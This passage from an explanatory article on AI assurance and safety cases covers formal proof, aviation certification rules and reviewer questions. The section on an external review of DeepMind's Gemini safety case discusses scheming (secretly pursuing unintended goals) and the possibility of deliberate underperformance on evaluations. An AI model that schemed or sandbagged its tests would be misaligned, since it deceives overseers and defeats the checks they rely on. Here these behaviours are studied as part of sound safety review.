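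It also helps to decide in advance what will count as a pass. Tan did this for a computer analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a more detailed calculation would give the same values. Under the rules set in advance, the result therefore could not count as a pass, and the question went to an engineer.

### What reviews of AI safety cases have found

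Formal proof plays a small part in the literature on AI safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviewed 112 studies and classified the evidence they use. About 42 explicitly use tests, user studies or similar observations, while about 14 use formal methods such as model checking or theorem proving.

The review found three common weaknesses. Many cases claim that a system is no worse than an existing one without establishing how safe that one is. Many also do not state how good the evidence has to be, and at most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release.

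The paper's own example is open to similar criticism. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. The claim is that this is at least as safe, fair and reliable as using two people. In a trial with 200 artificial bids, the two reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI system and 3.0% without it, a difference of less than one bid. The case also includes a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. If the rate counts bids on which the reviewers disagreed, 200 bids are too few to rule out a true rate slightly above 5%. Consistency is also weak evidence of fairness, because a person and an AI system can agree on an unfair score.

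A more detailed review concerns a 2025 safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the company, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, and tests showed that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

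In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. The review took six people about four person-months in total. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so this was not an independent test of the method. The reviewers found that the case did not define "severe harm". It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or which Google employees would use it.

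The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the premise about stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and cause enormous damage without stealth. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a scheming model would succeed.

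The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on a release or only for research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case, which made the review possible.

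A proof checker would not have found these problems, because they were in the definitions and premises. If severe harm requires two abilities and the model lacks one, it follows that the model cannot cause severe harm. This argument is easy to write in Lean, and the kernel would accept it.

### What credit authorities give for proofs

Aviation has detailed rules on when a proof can replace a test. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has had a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, since 2011. Under DO-333, developers may use proofs instead of some tests and reviews to show that software meets its requirements. They must write the specification in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound, and justify every assumption. They must also show by other means what test coverage measurements would have shown, such as that the program contains no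 unintended code. They must still test the software on the real aircraft computer.

Developers may also have to qualify their tools, which means showing that the tools are reliable enough for the job. Tan explains that how strict this qualification must be depends on the harm a tool's errors could do and on how critical the software is. A tool that generates flight code generally needs stricter qualification than a verifier, because a code generator's errors can end up in the aircraft, while a verifier can only fail to detect an error.

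These rules suit the median rule and the controller, which have exact specifications, but they are much harder to apply to the camera network. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and it extends the usual development process with steps for checking the data and the training. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI.

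The industry is also writing a standard for aircraft systems with learned parts, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027. Until the standard is published, any company's claim to follow ED-324 refers to a draft.

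Outside aviation, the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess properties such as local robustness. A network can do well in such an assessment and still fail at its task, such as recognising pedestrians.

Standards for cars and aircraft set how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for the most advanced AI models, so developers had to decide for themselves.

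### Keeping the case valid after a change

An assurance case applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. If its structure is clear, engineers can work out which evidence a change affects. For the braking system, the main possibilities are:

| Change | What to repeat | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker retrains the camera network | Tests for claim 2; tests for claim 5 if the output format changes | All the proofs; the brake tests |
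| A supplier replaces the radar | The comparison of the new guarantee with the old one; tests for claims 2 and 5 | The proofs; the brake tests |
| An update changes the controller's code | The proof for claim 3; tests for claim 5 | The evidence for the sensors and brakes |
| The carmaker extends the claim to wet roads | Tests of the sensors and brakes in rain; the threshold; the proofs for claims 3 and 7 | The proof about the median rule |

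After any of these changes, engineers also have to reconsider claim 8, because a new part can fail in new ways.

Some tools can do part of this work. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026), engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English. Software turns the requirements into formulas, sends them to suitable proof tools and puts the results into the assurance case. If the robot's design changes, the update can run automatically, but a person has to rewrite any requirement that changes.

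*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Each claim links to the proof that supports it, and a program rewrites the argument when results from the model checker PRISM change. Engineers still have to link the results of a second model checker by hand. The design also includes monitors that reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails, and an analysis that sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part for use during development.

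Engineers can miss a change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that companies often use language models owned by others, who may update them without notice. The case then describes a system that the company no longer runs. Conditions can also change gradually, for example as more people ride motorcycles. A case should therefore have an expiry date and a list of observations that would invalidate it sooner. The reviewers of DeepMind's case considered this especially important because developers want their models to get better at understanding their situation, one of the abilities the case relies on them lacking.

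### Questions for a reviewer

A company that calls its AI system "formally verified" has usually proved something about one part of it. A reviewer can find out how much the proof is worth by asking:

1. What does the theorem state in plain words, and which part of the system is it about?
2. Who decided that the formal statement matches the real requirement, and how well do they know the field? Tan points out that a signature records a decision but does not prove that the two match.
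3. Could a useless system also satisfy the theorem, such as a car that never moves?
4. What does the proof assume about the sensors, the users and the surroundings, and what is the evidence for each assumption?
5. Is the proof about the exact version that people use, on the same hardware?
6. Which tools have to be right for the proof to count, and has anyone rechecked it with different ones?
7. If the system has learned parts, what shows that their outputs mean what the rules take them to mean?
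8. How did the testers choose their cases, and could the developers have tuned the system to them?
9. Who tried to show that the claim is false, and what did they find?
10. Which doubts remain, and who accepted them?
11. What change would make the proof or the tests out of date, and how would anyone notice?
12. If everything in the case is true, what harm could the system still do?
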